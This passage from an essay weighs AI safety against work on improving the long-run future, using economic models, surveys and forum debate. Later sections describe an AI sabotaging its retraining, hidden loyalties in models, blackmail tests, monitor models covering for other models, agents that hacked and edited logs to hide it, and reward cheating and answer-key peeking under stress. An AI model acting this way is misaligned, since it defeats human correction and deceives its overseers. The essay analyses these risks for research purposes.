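K is money, L is labour, and A is how well the movement's culture, institutions and knowledge let it use both. MacAskill thinks that α is below 0.5 for work on existential risk or better futures, because both depend more on labour than on money. If α is 0.4 and we apply the model to safety alone, tripling the money raises the value of one more worker by a factor of 3^0.4, or about 1.55. Safety funding has roughly tripled in a year, so the field would now lose about 55% more value when a worker leaves. MacAskill suspects that money is an even poorer substitute for people than this model assumes, in which case the loss would be larger still.

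He expects this to change once AI can do the work, because an organisation could then buy as much AI labour as it can afford. Topaz and colleagues think it plausible that AI will automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work. If so, losing a researcher would stop mattering sooner than losing someone who can run an organisation or negotiate with a government.

### Recruits, student groups and senior attention

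Flourishing-focused work could also bring people into safety. MacAskill thinks effective altruism has become "intellectually adrift" and that the newer areas, which have many unanswered questions, would make it attractive again to clever and ambitious people. Some of them might then decide that preventing takeover is more urgent. If the ideas attract 100 people who would otherwise have ignored AI, and ten of them become typical safety workers, they would replace ten of the 15 workers lost to safety in the first example.

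The little evidence available suggests that people more often move from safety towards flourishing than the reverse. Ben Millwood, commenting on Hutchinson's post, said that he worried about extinction first and added other dangers as he thought in more detail about what could go wrong. He wasn't sure whether his path was typical. Most of Forethought's staff also moved from safety towards flourishing. But its staff don't include people who read its research and then took a job in safety, so their careers can't show how common that is.

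MacAskill wants effective altruism and safety groups at universities to hold shared events on preparing for AGI, and safety groups to cover more of the newer areas. Running both groups is easy at a large university with many volunteers, but where the only organizer is a student with time for one group, that student has to choose. MacAskill calculates that a 20-year-old may be ready too late to help with alignment, but the student can't work out from this which group will recruit more people.

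Competition for course time looks less serious. If 30% of a ten-week course covered causes beyond the usual four, as MacAskill proposes, that would be three weeks. BlueDot's course on AGI strategy already includes reading on AI-enabled coups, and he would like it to go further. A student who has spent seven weeks on other subjects, including AI safety, is unlikely to abandon safety because of three weeks on digital minds and space, but might apply for a different first job.

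MacAskill also wants experienced people, many of whom now work on AI, to post on the EA Forum, go to conferences and talk about effective altruism on podcasts. He thinks even two posts or podcasts a year from each would make a big difference. If 50 people each did two a year and spent two days on each, that would take 200 working days, a little less than one person's working year. Even if their time is worth five times that of a typical safety worker, the loss would be less than five typical workers do in a year, and some of what they say would be about safety.

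Losing experienced staff altogether would harm safety work more. A commenter named Nick warned MacAskill against encouraging people to switch causes too soon after they have built up skills and contacts in one. He added that the switch might be fairly easy for philosophers and people who work on AI. That suggests the newer areas could grow quickly, but people who already work on AI are also the ones safety organizations most want to keep. MacAskill replied that many social movements lose much of their impact because they get stuck on old priorities.

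### How to measure displacement

No study has measured displacement. Estimates of s and p, including those in the tables above, are guesses, and the histories of a few people at one organisation can't replace data on the whole area.

The easiest way to start would be to ask everyone who applies for a flourishing job or fellowship what they will do if they don't get it, and which other offers they have. Forethought showed an interest in a related question in October 2025, when it offered £10,000 to anyone who referred a senior researcher whom it hired and would not otherwise have found. The answer would show whether the referral made a difference to Forethought's hiring, but not whether the researcher would otherwise have gone into safety.

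People's predictions about themselves are often wrong, so it would be better to follow the applicants who narrowly missed out, since they are similar to the people who got the jobs. If 40% of them are working on safety two years later, s is probably around 40%. Forethought alone hires too few people for this to work well. With 25 such applicants, a result of 40% would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 20% to 60%, so several organisations would have to pool their records.

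Safety employers have the information about p. When a candidate turns them down to work on flourishing, they could record how that person compared with whoever they hired instead, and how long the job stayed empty. Safety work loses very little if the replacement is nearly as good and starts the same month, but it loses a great deal if a grantmaking job stays empty for a year.

The safety fellowships could measure the gains by asking applicants which ideas first interested them in AI and what they would have done if they hadn't come across those ideas. More than 2,000 fellows are expected in 2026, so even a small number of people who came from work on digital minds or the long-run future would show up in the answers.

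## How should a community divide its effort under uncertainty?

A community could know exactly what safety loses when people move to flourishing-focused work and still not know how many people should move. A common answer is to do some of each. Joseph Chu, a voter whose comment appears in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), suggested working on both extinction and bad futures as "cause area portfolio diversification", to manage the risk.

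People give two reasons for dividing effort between AI safety and the quality of the long-run future, and they often treat them as one. The first is diminishing returns. Each area runs out of its best projects, so money eventually does more good in the other. The second is that nobody knows which area matters more. Only the first justifies a split by itself for someone who wants to do as much good as possible in expectation.

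### What doubt adds

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion, and every $1 million it spends on safety does two units of good, however much it spends. Flourishing work has a 10% chance of doing ten units of good per $1 million and a 90% chance of doing nothing, which averages to one unit per $1 million. Although the foundation is unsure which area is better, every $1 million it moves from safety to flourishing loses one unit of good in expectation, so it should spend everything on safety.

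Investors spread their savings because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their money would help. An altruist who thinks the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first has no such reason. Many effective altruists are less sure about taking this risk-neutral approach. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) reports that respondents were, on average, neither for nor against it, even if it made them more likely to achieve nothing. Someone who wants to be fairly confident of having done some good does have a reason to spread their effort.

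Uncertainty matters much more if the foundation can learn from its early spending. Suppose it spends $50 million on flourishing first and finds out whether that work succeeds before spending the other $950 million. If it succeeds, the rest goes to flourishing and does 9,500 units of good. If it fails, the rest goes to safety and does 1,900. Including the 50 units expected from the trial itself, the expected total is 2,710 units, compared with 2,000 for spending everything on safety at once. The trial is worth running even though each dollar spent on it does, on average, only half as much good as a dollar spent on safety.

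The research might be worth funding even if timelines are short. The foundation loses 50 units if the results come too late to guide the rest of its spending and gains 710 if they come in time, so a 7% chance of getting them in time is enough to make the expected gain larger than the expected loss.

The weak point of a trial is that it would reveal only near-term results. A few years of work on preventing AI-enabled coups might show whether companies adopt safeguards and legislators pass laws, but nobody will learn in time to adjust a budget whether those laws improved the far future.

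Still, some questions about tractability take little effort to investigate. In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) imagines a button that halves the value of the world when someone presses it. The blogger argues that even if we were pretty sure nobody could reverse the effect, at least 100 people should be looking for a way. Bentham's Bulldog works for Forethought, so the conclusion is unsurprising. The argument does justify a small research effort, but not a large programme before that research has found anything.

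### A rule for splitting effort

A more exact answer depends on how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt's essay *Areas of endeavour* explains why the returns to a whole field are often roughly logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in spending adds a similar benefit. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, and that the cheaper problems matter as much on average as the expensive ones. Solving the three groups would cost about $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, so each group does about the same amount of good at ten times the cost of the one before.

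Cotton-Barratt found much the same pattern whether people choose the best problems, choose the easiest or work on all of them at once. If both safety and flourishing have logarithmic returns, the good that a community does is:

G = a log x + b log(1 − x)

Here x is the share of effort that goes to safety and 1 − x is the share that goes to flourishing. The weights, a and b, measure how much good one more dollar would do in each area if both had the same budget. In practice the budgets differ, so an extra dollar adds good in proportion to a/x in safety and b/(1 − x) in flourishing. If one of these is higher, the community can do more good by moving money towards it. The best split makes them equal:

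a/x = b/(1 − x), so x = a/(a + b)

Flourishing gets the rest, b/(a + b). If flourishing has a tenth of safety's weight, with a = 10 and b = 1, its best share is 1/11, or about 9%. If its current share is 1%, an extra dollar there adds 1/0.01 = 100, while an extra dollar for safety adds 10/0.99, or about 10. Someone can therefore believe that safety should get ten times as much money as flourishing and also that the next dollar would do about ten times as much good in flourishing.

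Raising the share for flourishing from 1% to 9% would do as much good as increasing the community's whole budget by 13%. But with these weights, a 30% share would be slightly worse than 1%.

| Weight of flourishing relative to safety | Best share for flourishing | Good done by the next dollar in flourishing, relative to safety, at a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 990 times |
| 1 | 50% | 99 times |
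| 0.1 | 9% | 9.9 times |
| 0.01 | 1% | About the same |

This rule helps show how the two reasons for a portfolio fit together. Suppose a community is sure that only one of the two areas matters, and thinks there is an 80% chance that it is safety. If returns are logarithmic, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the best split is 80% for safety and 20% for the other area. This split depends on diminishing returns as well as uncertainty. If every dollar did as much good as the last, a community with the same beliefs would do best to give all its money to safety.

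### Where do the weights come from?

An area's weight is the size of the problem multiplied by its tractability. The formula already accounts for how much effort each area receives, so neglectedness doesn't affect the best split. It only affects how far the community is from that split.

MacAskill and Trammell guess that non-flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as non-survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Taken literally, this means flourishing should get one to ten times as much weight as safety, or 50–91% of the effort. For the pessimist who put survival at 30% and flourishing at 0.5, non-flourishing is only 0.43 times as large a problem as non-survival. With the same guesses about tractability, flourishing should then get between 0.4% and 4% of the effort.

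There may be a limit to how low tractability can go. In *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025), the supplement that contains their formula, MacAskill and Trammell point out that a community with logarithmic returns would need about 1,000 times the resources to solve 10% of a problem that is ten times less tractable than usual. If the problem were ten times more tractable than usual, one doubling of effort would nearly solve it. They conclude that problems which seem at all tractable usually differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100. But they make an exception for problems that nobody has any plan for attacking, such as time travel. Manheim's complaint that the long-run future has no "control knob" amounts to saying that flourishing is one of these exceptions.

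How far the community is from the best split depends on who counts as working on flourishing. Bentham's Bulldog estimates that around ten people are specifically trying to bring about a near-best future, while the Forethought researcher, counting more broadly, guessed 50. If safety has 1,100 people and flourishing gets a tenth of safety's weight, one more person would do 11 times as much good in flourishing as in safety on the lower count, and 2.2 times as much on the higher one.

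During the debate week, the commenter OllieBase objected that nearly every political movement tries to steer humanity in a better direction. Shiller replied that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years, and that far fewer people are planning for a time when AGI is commonplace. This reply seems right about the rights of digital minds but is less convincing about preserving democracy, where many people with no interest in AGI do useful work.

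### What if returns diminish more slowly?

The 9% in the example depends heavily on the logarithm. Economists often use a more general curve in which the value of another dollar falls in proportion to spending raised to a power, η (the Greek letter eta). The best ratio of flourishing to safety spending is then:

flourishing / safety = (b/a)^(1/η)

Returns are logarithmic when η is 1 and linear when η is 0. With linear returns, the billionth dollar does as much good as the first. In the table, flourishing always has a tenth of safety's weight, and only η changes.

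| η | Best share for flourishing | Good done by the next dollar in flourishing, relative to safety, at a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0% | 0.1 times |
| 0.375 | 0.2% | 0.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1% | About the same |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 9% | 9.9 times |
| 2 | 24% | 980 times |

As returns get closer to linear, small differences in weight produce lopsided splits. If η is 0.1, someone who gives safety twice the weight of flourishing should give it 99.9% of the money, and someone with the opposite weights should give 99.9% to flourishing.

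According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Coefficient Giving treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, which corresponds to a value of 1, but used 0.375 for GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on global health. The lower figure makes sense for a charity that hands out mosquito nets, because the next district usually needs nets about as much as the last one did. Research seems more likely to run out of easy problems. But if safety's returns were as close to linear as GiveWell's, a 1% share for flourishing would be nearly five times too high.

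Nobody has measured η for either area. In *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?*, Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (November 2025) asked effective altruists what they would need to know before giving away $20 million. One commenter, ElliotTep, wanted to know how quickly returns fall in each area after another $10 million, $50 million, $100 million or $500 million. The answer would help settle this part of the dispute, but Clatterbuck and colleagues report that most research now compares projects within a cause and seldom compares causes. Another commenter, Noah Birnbaum, complained that people choose areas such as digital minds and space governance because the numbers are enormous. He said this is true of many areas, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

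### New fields can have increasing returns

The logarithm is also inaccurate for very small fields, as Cotton-Barratt warns. It implies that the first dollar in any field is infinitely valuable, so the rule gives money to every area with a weight above zero, including hopeless ones. In reality, the first few people in a field may achieve nothing until they have colleagues, an employer and someone who will listen to them.

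Suppose 100 people in a community all work on safety, and the good they do is 10 times the natural logarithm of their number. Someone proposes a research group on digital minds that would do two units of good with ten members and nothing with fewer. Moving one person to the group would reduce the good done by safety work by 0.1 units, and moving five would reduce it by 0.5, with no gain in either case. Moving ten would reduce it by 1.05 units but gain 2. The community should therefore move ten people or none, and moving five is worse than either. If the group would do only one unit of good, the community should leave everyone in safety.

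This means estimates of what the next dollar will achieve can be too low or too high. A donor who tests a new field with one small grant might see no results and wrongly give up. But supporters of a failing field can always claim that it needs a bit more money to reach its threshold, so they should say beforehand how large the field has to be and what they expect it to achieve.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks early work on flourishing can achieve a lot with relatively little effort. John Locke influenced democracy when few people were writing about how it could develop, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had a large effect on the debate about AI. These are famous successes, so we can't infer from them how much the typical early thinker achieves.

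Zach Stein-Perlman, who now works at Forethought, was less encouraging when he voted in the debate week. He was optimistic about the very best work on improving the future, but expected most of what people would do at the margin to be confused or doomed. He thought this was less true of AI safety. If he is right, returns to work on improving the future start high and then fall quickly, so it should get only a small share of the community's effort, though its best projects should be funded immediately.

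### Is AI too important for a portfolio?

Longtermists who work on AI and object to portfolios mainly argue that advanced AI will probably turn out either extremely well or extremely badly, and that no other cause has upsides or downsides that large. They accept that returns to AI work diminish, but think the returns started so high that one more person still does far more good there than in the next best cause.

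That is a serious argument against leaving AI for nuclear war or climate change, but much of it doesn't apply to the present dispute. AI rights, AI character and AI-enabled coups are all about AI, and people worry about who will own the stars mainly because AI could make settling them possible so soon. If the size of the stakes is a reason to work on AI, it is a reason to work on these problems as well as alignment. By the same reasoning, anyone who expects alignment to succeed by default should turn to working on who controls AI and for whose benefit.

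The claim about returns still applies. If a critic gives safety 1,000 times the weight of flourishing, the best share for flourishing is 0.1%, or about one person in a field of 1,150. If 50 people already work on flourishing, most of them should then move to safety. But the critic needs evidence for the factor of 1,000, and the importance of AI isn't evidence for it, because AI matters to both kinds of work.

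### What should one person do?

A community can put 91% of its effort into safety and 9% into flourishing, but a researcher who divided every week that way would probably do both jobs badly. Individuals should look at what everyone else is doing and choose the area where one more person does the most good. If 1,000 people work in the two areas, with ten on flourishing when the best number is 91, the next person should work on flourishing full time, even if they think safety is ten times as important. Once 91 people work on flourishing, the next person does equal good in either area and can choose the one they are better at.

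Personal fit can matter before the community reaches the best split. If someone is five times as productive in safety as in flourishing, the tenfold advantage of working on flourishing when it gets 1% of the effort shrinks to twofold for them. By the time the community is halfway to the best split, that person should already prefer safety.

General advice is risky because many people can follow it at once. If 200 of the 1,000 move to flourishing after reading the same essay, that area's share rises to 21%, and the next person to join would do less than 40% as much good there as in safety. Anyone who recommends a neglected area should therefore say when people should stop moving into it.

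The same difference applies to donors. Someone with $10,000 can't noticeably change the returns in either area, so they should give it all to the better one. Coefficient Giving can fully fund the best projects in a small field with a fraction of its budget, so it needs to divide its own giving between areas.

A community also has to decide whose interests it represents. Ozzie Gooen (2025), commenting on the debate vote, worried that much work on the value of the future is close to zero-sum, because if utilitarians get another 5% of the universe for their aims, everyone else gets 5% less. Such work could deserve a lot of effort from utilitarians but none from a community that includes their rivals. Preventing a dictatorship is less zero-sum, since nearly everyone outside the ruling group would gain.

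### What people choose when asked

About 1,850 people answered the questions about priorities in the 2024 EA Survey, the most recent large survey on the subject. Pedersen and Moss asked them to rate each cause on a five-point scale, from no resources to top priority. About 70% rated AI risks at or near the top of the scale, and 35% rated them top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty.

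But flourishing-focused work was not on the list. Someone who cared most about AI rights might have given "AI risks" a high rating, and so might someone who wanted every spare dollar to go to alignment. A separate question asked how effective altruism should divide its resources. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, gives the average share for longtermist causes as 35%, rising to 38.9% among highly engaged respondents. That category also includes global catastrophic risks, so safety and flourishing both come out of the same 35%. (The averages for the four categories add up to about 106%, so they are not an exact budget.)

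Respondents to the survey disagreed about beliefs that would give flourishing a high weight. On average, they were mildly sceptical that most expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings, with one cluster strongly disagreeing and another neutral. They were also split on whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good.

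In the debate-week vote of March 2025, participants weighed preventing extinction against improving the futures where we survive. Under Tremlett's definition of the margin, a yes vote meant that the next talented person or funder with no preference between the two should support preventing extinction. The wrap-up post, *Best of*, presents the final vote as an image, and the comments show why even an exact average would be hard to interpret.

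Owen Cotton-Barratt thought AI risk deserved the most attention but voted against the statement, because most AI takeovers would leave some intelligence in existence. Robi Rahman assumed Cotton-Barratt had moved the slider the wrong way. William Kiely ignored the official definition of extinction and counted takeovers that kill all humans, so he voted fairly strongly in favour. According to the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, MacAskill had predicted this confusion and expected few people who properly understood the question to vote yes.

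Tractability was one of the most common reasons for voting yes. Buck Shlegeris thought making good futures better was probably more important but much less tractable. Others voted no because they feared the average future would contain more suffering than happiness. Colbourn thought the votes were not very informative without each voter's estimate of extinction risk. He put the chance of extinction within five years above 50%, and thought many who voted no would change their minds if they did the same.

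MacAskill's survey at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026 had much clearer options. The 16 respondents were choosing where to send one highly capable person, and his comment on Hutchinson's post gives their combined ranking of all nine areas:

1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
2. Misaligned AI that seeks power
3. AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making, tied with post-AGI governance
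5. Biological risk
6. AI character
7. AI wellbeing and rights
8. Acausal trade, meaning cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can predict each other
9. Space governance

With so few ballots, two or three people could reverse a close result. Still, the respondents ranked AI rights and space governance low, even though they ranked concentration of power above misaligned AI. They seem to favour the parts of flourishing-focused work that are most urgent and closest to ordinary politics.

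The question was about one more person, so the ranking doesn't show how the respondents would divide the whole field. Someone could put concentration of power first because so few people work on it, and still want 90% of the total effort to go to work on misaligned AI.

Cameron Holmes suggested a division when he voted in March 2025. He compared the arrival of advanced AI to an exam in which humanity needs a pass to avoid extinction and an A to flourish. He thought perhaps 1–5% of effort was going into the questions needed for an A, and that 5–20% might make sense. If returns are logarithmic, the 5–20% range implies giving flourishing between about a twentieth and a quarter of the weight given to safety. Colbourn replied that the extra questions are part of the main exam, and that if humanity gets them wrong everyone still dies, perhaps a bit more slowly.

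## How much work serves both aims, and where do the two conflict?

If Colbourn is right that every question belongs to the same exam, some work should help humanity both to survive and to have a good future. Tremlett deliberately excluded this possibility from the debate week, treating reducing extinction and improving the future as mutually exclusive so that the debate would have two sides. Cotton-Barratt commented in Tremlett's discussion thread that the debate question gave little guidance, because a lot of what people do affects both.

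He went further in a short post of 20 March 2025 in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes* (2024), a running collection of his notes. He thinks the best futures come from having a good reflective process in charge of the world, and that people are racing to put one in charge before a bad one takes over. Preventing takeovers, whether by AI or by a few humans, keeps bad processes out. Building a good one will take AI tools for better reasoning and coordination, which would also help people avoid extinction.

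Cotton-Barratt compared this mixed work with work that does less for survival, such as spreading good values or heading off the very worst futures. He thought the mixed work had more leverage, even for improving the future. That is a bold claim, because one would expect specialised work to be better at its single aim. He gave no figures and apologised for being abstract. The claim also depends on his view that good reflection leads to good outcomes. Someone who expects people to reflect carefully and still disagree about what matters has more reason to spread particular values now.

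The table groups the main projects by which aim they would help more. Most of the projects come from MacAskill's list in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*.

| Mostly survival | Both | Mostly flourishing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing AI models for hidden goals | Preventing AI-enabled coups | Deciding who owns other star systems |
| AI control | Choosing the character of AI systems | Legal rights for AIs |
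| Preventing engineered pandemics | Slowing the most dangerous phase of AI development | Spreading good values |
| | AI tools for better reasoning | |

These are differences of degree. MacAskill thinks, for example, that a pandemic that killed billions without ending humanity could destroy democracies and leave people less trusting and less open-minded, so even pandemic prevention helps flourishing somewhat.

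### Preventing coups

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three dangers. A leader could have AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to an institution. Someone could hide a loyalty in a model so well that nobody detects it. Or a small group could keep for itself the best AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design. Plotters have usually needed many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse to take part, but loyal AI would remove that obstacle.

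In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill gives a more general reason for concern. Once human labour is worth little, whoever can spend the most on running AI will have the most brainpower available.

Preventing a dictatorship helps flourishing (F) by keeping power divided, so no small group can decide the future for everyone. It mostly raises F because a dictatorship might still preserve some value. The methods used to prevent one also help survival. A test that finds a loyalty an engineer planted in a model may also find a goal the model picked up by accident in training. Information security strict enough to stop senior executives from secretly using a model also makes it harder for a criminal to steal the model, or for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

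Other safeguards do less for survival. Armies could buy AI from several companies, and several branches of government could oversee its use. Both measures would make it harder for hidden loyalties in one company's AI to decide the outcome of a coup, but buying from several companies would also give more companies a reason to build military AI.

Some measures against autocracy could increase the danger from misaligned AI. To stop autocracies from dominating the world, MacAskill suggests, among other measures, speeding up AI development in democracies by removing unnecessary regulation while keeping safety measures. He warns that actions like this could feed an arms race. A safety researcher could therefore support the tests for secret loyalties but oppose the acceleration, although both are meant to prevent autocracy.

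### Choosing an AI's character

An AI's character is the set of values and habits that its developer trains into it. Forethought's essay on improving the future distinguishes this from two other ways to keep AI safe, corrigibility and AI control. Suppose a president asks an AI adviser to help postpone an election. An adviser with good values would push back. A corrigible adviser would let its supervisors correct it or shut it down. Under AI control, other systems would monitor the adviser and report anything suspicious to a human.

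MacAskill thinks an AI's values matter more if we care about flourishing, for two reasons. If people stay in charge, they will rely on AI for advice, and an AI with good character could steer them towards better aims. If AI takes over, its values will determine what happens next. An AI that cared somewhat about people might leave them a flourishing society on Earth and do something worthwhile with the rest of the solar system and beyond.

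The second benefit could be large. Suppose, as in MacAskill's main example, there is a 20% chance of failure and a surviving future is worth 0.1. Suppose also that every failure is an AI takeover, and that better character would raise the value of a takeover from zero to 0.03. V would rise from 0.08 to 0.086, the same increase as if safety researchers cut the chance of takeover from 20% to 14%.

But an AI with strong values may resist attempts to change them, especially if it thinks the people trying to do so are wrong. With these numbers, character training could raise the chance of takeover to almost 29% before it did more harm than good. If it raised the value of a takeover only to 0.001, that limit would be about 20.2%. Anyone who also cares about people alive today should accept less extra risk than this.

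MacAskill accepts that there may be major trade-offs between giving AI systems good values and making them corrigible. He would like them to be morally uncertain and to want to do whatever is really good, because an AI that reasons about ethics can correct flaws in its own reasoning, whereas one that starts with a flawed moral view tends to keep it. But he expects companies to prefer models that give predictable, uncontroversial answers, and the risk of losing control gives companies another reason to prefer them. He still wants researchers to work on corrigibility and control, which reduce the chance of takeover and allow more time for other work.

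The character traits that most clearly serve both aims are therefore those that leave people able to correct the AI. An AI adviser can refuse to help postpone the election, explain why, and still let its developer retrain it. If it sabotages the retraining because it is sure it is right, it may protect that election, but it is much more dangerous.

### Slowing the most dangerous phase

The intelligence explosion is the period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. Slowing it would give safety researchers longer to test each generation of models before it helps build the next. It would also postpone many decisions about power, rights and space at once, which is why MacAskill likes it. Dai, MacAskill, Colbourn and Dickens all want a pause, though Dai and MacAskill disagree about how long it should last.

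Forethought's essay suggests several measures. The leading country could avoid pooling its companies' computing power, because pooling would roughly triple the amount available for the largest training runs. It could require safety tests for any AI that helps develop other AI, and keep human decisions essential at each step. Countries could also agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year.

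A country that slows down may lose to one that doesn't, so both may race even if each would prefer that neither did.

MacAskill gives two reasons for hope. Leaders who are already on top have a lot to lose from an economy that doubles every six months, growing about 1,000-fold in five years. Spying would also make a sudden sprint hard to hide, so each country could respond to what the other was doing and both could gain from keeping their promises. The second reason seems good for limits on power stations, which are hard to hide. It is weaker for limits on better algorithms, and MacAskill thinks laws to slow software progress would be hard to enforce.

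### Is it safer to have one project?

Another way to avoid a race is to build superintelligence in a single project. Its developers could stop when they found a problem, without worrying that a rival would pass them. Governments would also have fewer sites to protect from theft. But whoever ran the project might end up controlling everything else, so the plan could help survival while damaging flourishing.

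Suppose centralisation raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90% but lowers F from 0.1 to 0.08. V falls from 0.08 to 0.072, so the plan does more harm than good. For someone who puts the initial chance of survival at 30% and expects the same changes, S rises to 40% and V rises from 0.03 to 0.032. The pessimist should therefore support the single project and the optimist should oppose it, even though they expect it to change S and F by the same amounts.

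MacAskill concludes in Forethought's essay that single-project plans look worse once flourishing counts. He thinks the same of restricting the widespread use of helpful AI out of fear that misaligned systems will collude. He prefers three arrangements that keep a lead without giving one group all the power:

- one country leads, with power spread across several companies and strong protection against a human takeover
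- a coalition of democracies leads, with power balanced between its members
- the whole world shares a single project

Each alternative either gives up some of the safety that centralisation was supposed to bring or is hard to achieve. Several companies in one country can still race each other, and a coalition may still have to race China. MacAskill calls a joint project with China extremely infeasible in today's politics, though he notes that Egypt and Israel became strategic partners after several wars.

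The same essay contains an argument for centralisation. Suppose a near-best future requires society to get five separate decisions right. If five independent bodies each have a 70% chance of getting their decision right, the chance that all five do is about 17%. A single ruler who has a 50% chance of getting all five right, and otherwise gets all five wrong, is less reliable on each decision but about three times as likely to get them all right.

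MacAskill thinks this reasoning has some force but gives several reasons to be wary of acting on it. People may misjudge who is responsible enough to hold power, particularly if they conclude that they are. Grabbing power also provokes opposition, whereas people tend to support plans that benefit everyone. The numbers also depend on the ruler being consistently right or consistently wrong. If the ruler instead had an independent 60% chance of getting each decision right, the chance of getting all five right would be about 8%, less than half the chance with separate bodies.

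### Space law and rights for AIs

Work on space law does much less to reduce the risk of AI takeover. MacAskill expects the default rule in space to be "seizers keepers", under which whoever reaches a resource first keeps it. A better rule could greatly improve the future, but it wouldn't make a misaligned AI any safer.

Rules for our own solar system are a partial exception. A company or country that captured much of the sun's energy could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them, so limiting how much each can capture would also help prevent a concentration of power. Forethought's essay suggests that these limits could be delayed until an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Countries may be more willing to accept limits that don't restrict them yet.

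Work on space law takes some time from lawyers and diplomats, but it rarely gets in the way of safety measures. Giving AIs legal rights can conflict with safety more directly. Ben West raised this in the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, recalling that MacAskill had discussed it on a podcast. Rights might protect digital beings from harm, but there could be so many more digital beings than humans that giving them rights would effectively disempower humans immediately. MacAskill agreed that any particular project to promote flourishing might do harm.

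Another commenter replied that a world full of happy digital beings would be a flourishing one, even if they had disempowered humans. The commenter quoted the philosopher Peter Singer, who had told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would side with invading aliens if they would be happier on Earth than we are. Someone else found this "pretty chilling". If Singer is right, humans losing power is bad only if it leads to a worse world. Most people would disagree, and an AI company or government that acted on Singer's view would be deciding for everyone else without their consent.

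Whether giving AIs rights helps or hurts safety depends largely on which rights they get. A right to be switched off on request, or not to suffer, gives an AI very little power over anyone, while a right to vote gives it a lot. Economic rights are harder to judge. MacAskill thinks that treating AIs well and paying them for their work would leave them better off and so reduce their incentive to take over. Having to pay them could also slow the intelligence explosion. But he warns that too many rights too early could make losing control more likely. If AIs did nearly all the work and kept their wages, they could soon own most of the world's new wealth and use it to buy influence.

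In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, some respondents thought that concerns about safety and welfare were likely to conflict. Others thought that people should pursue AI welfare through AI safety, because humans seldom grant rights that require sacrifices unless they benefit too. On this view, the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages could help both humans and AIs. An AI that can earn money and win a lawsuit has less reason to take what it wants by force, and more to lose if it tries. These rights reduce the risk only if the AI expects courts to enforce them and couldn't get much more by taking over.

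### AI welfare against AI safety

Safety measures could also harm the AIs themselves. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argue that there may be a tension, because many measures that safety researchers recommend would be ethically troubling if AI systems had interests of their own. Researchers confine, watch, alter and shut down models. They also deceive models, for example by telling one that it is about to be replaced to see whether it will resort to blackmail.

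A safety test may wrong the AI model being tested, though only if the model can be harmed. Cancelling the test could leave people exposed to a dangerous system. Long, Sebo and Sims want researchers to look for measures that are good for both safety and AI welfare.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another possible conflict. A model that checks another as part of AI control might care about that model's welfare and hide the other's misbehaviour to save it from being shut down. Nobody has established that this happens in current models. Models that don't care about each other can also cause harm, for instance by escalating conflicts with each other.

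#### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, objects to protecting AI welfare. In an interview reported in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), the host asked whether Microsoft would ever copy Anthropic, which in October had banned sustained, needless cruelty towards its models. "Not while I'm around," Suleyman said. He argued that telling a model during training that its developer will look after its welfare and feelings makes it "extremely difficult to control".

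In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) argues that an AI system that has learned to see itself as a possible victim will act as though people owe it freedom. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. Claude then expresses this uncertainty, and Suleyman says Anthropic treats that as a sign that Claude may have an inner self. He thinks AI is not conscious and that consciousness probably requires a living body.

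He also describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, told to get the highest score on a benchmark, exchanged more than 70,000 messages to coordinate a hacking attack and edited their logs to hide what they had done. He asks readers to imagine that these agents had also believed humans were unfairly imprisoning them.

Suleyman is right that a model's statements about its inner life are weak evidence if its developer trained it to make them. His claim about control is harder to assess, because he cites no experiment that compares models trained with and without this kind of language. By his own account, the agents in the incident didn't need to believe they had rights in order to coordinate and deceive people. The incident therefore shows that AI agents can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that concern for their welfare makes them more dangerous. Still, the risk he describes is plausible,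 and developers could test for it before they put more of this language into training.

#### Can better welfare make AI safer?

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should care about welfare-like states even if AI feels nothing. By "functional welfare" they mean behaviour and dispositions that resemble signs of welfare in people or animals and that vary with the model's representation of how well it is meeting its goals. Google's model Gemma 3 27B showed more frustration and became more likely to break rules when they repeatedly rejected its answers. The rate at which it looked at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Training it further on its own narrated solutions reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking.

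They also cite experiments in which researchers artificially strengthened a pattern inside a model. Strengthening a pattern linked to desperation raised the model's rate of blackmail in a test from 22% to 72%, and its rate of cheating to get a reward from 5% to 70%. Strengthening one linked to pain took models from almost never harming the user to doing so in 25–75% of trials. But distressing circumstances alone never led the models in the pain experiment to choose the harmful option. Jhaveri and colleagues say that naturally occurring states are weaker, and they call their results preliminary.

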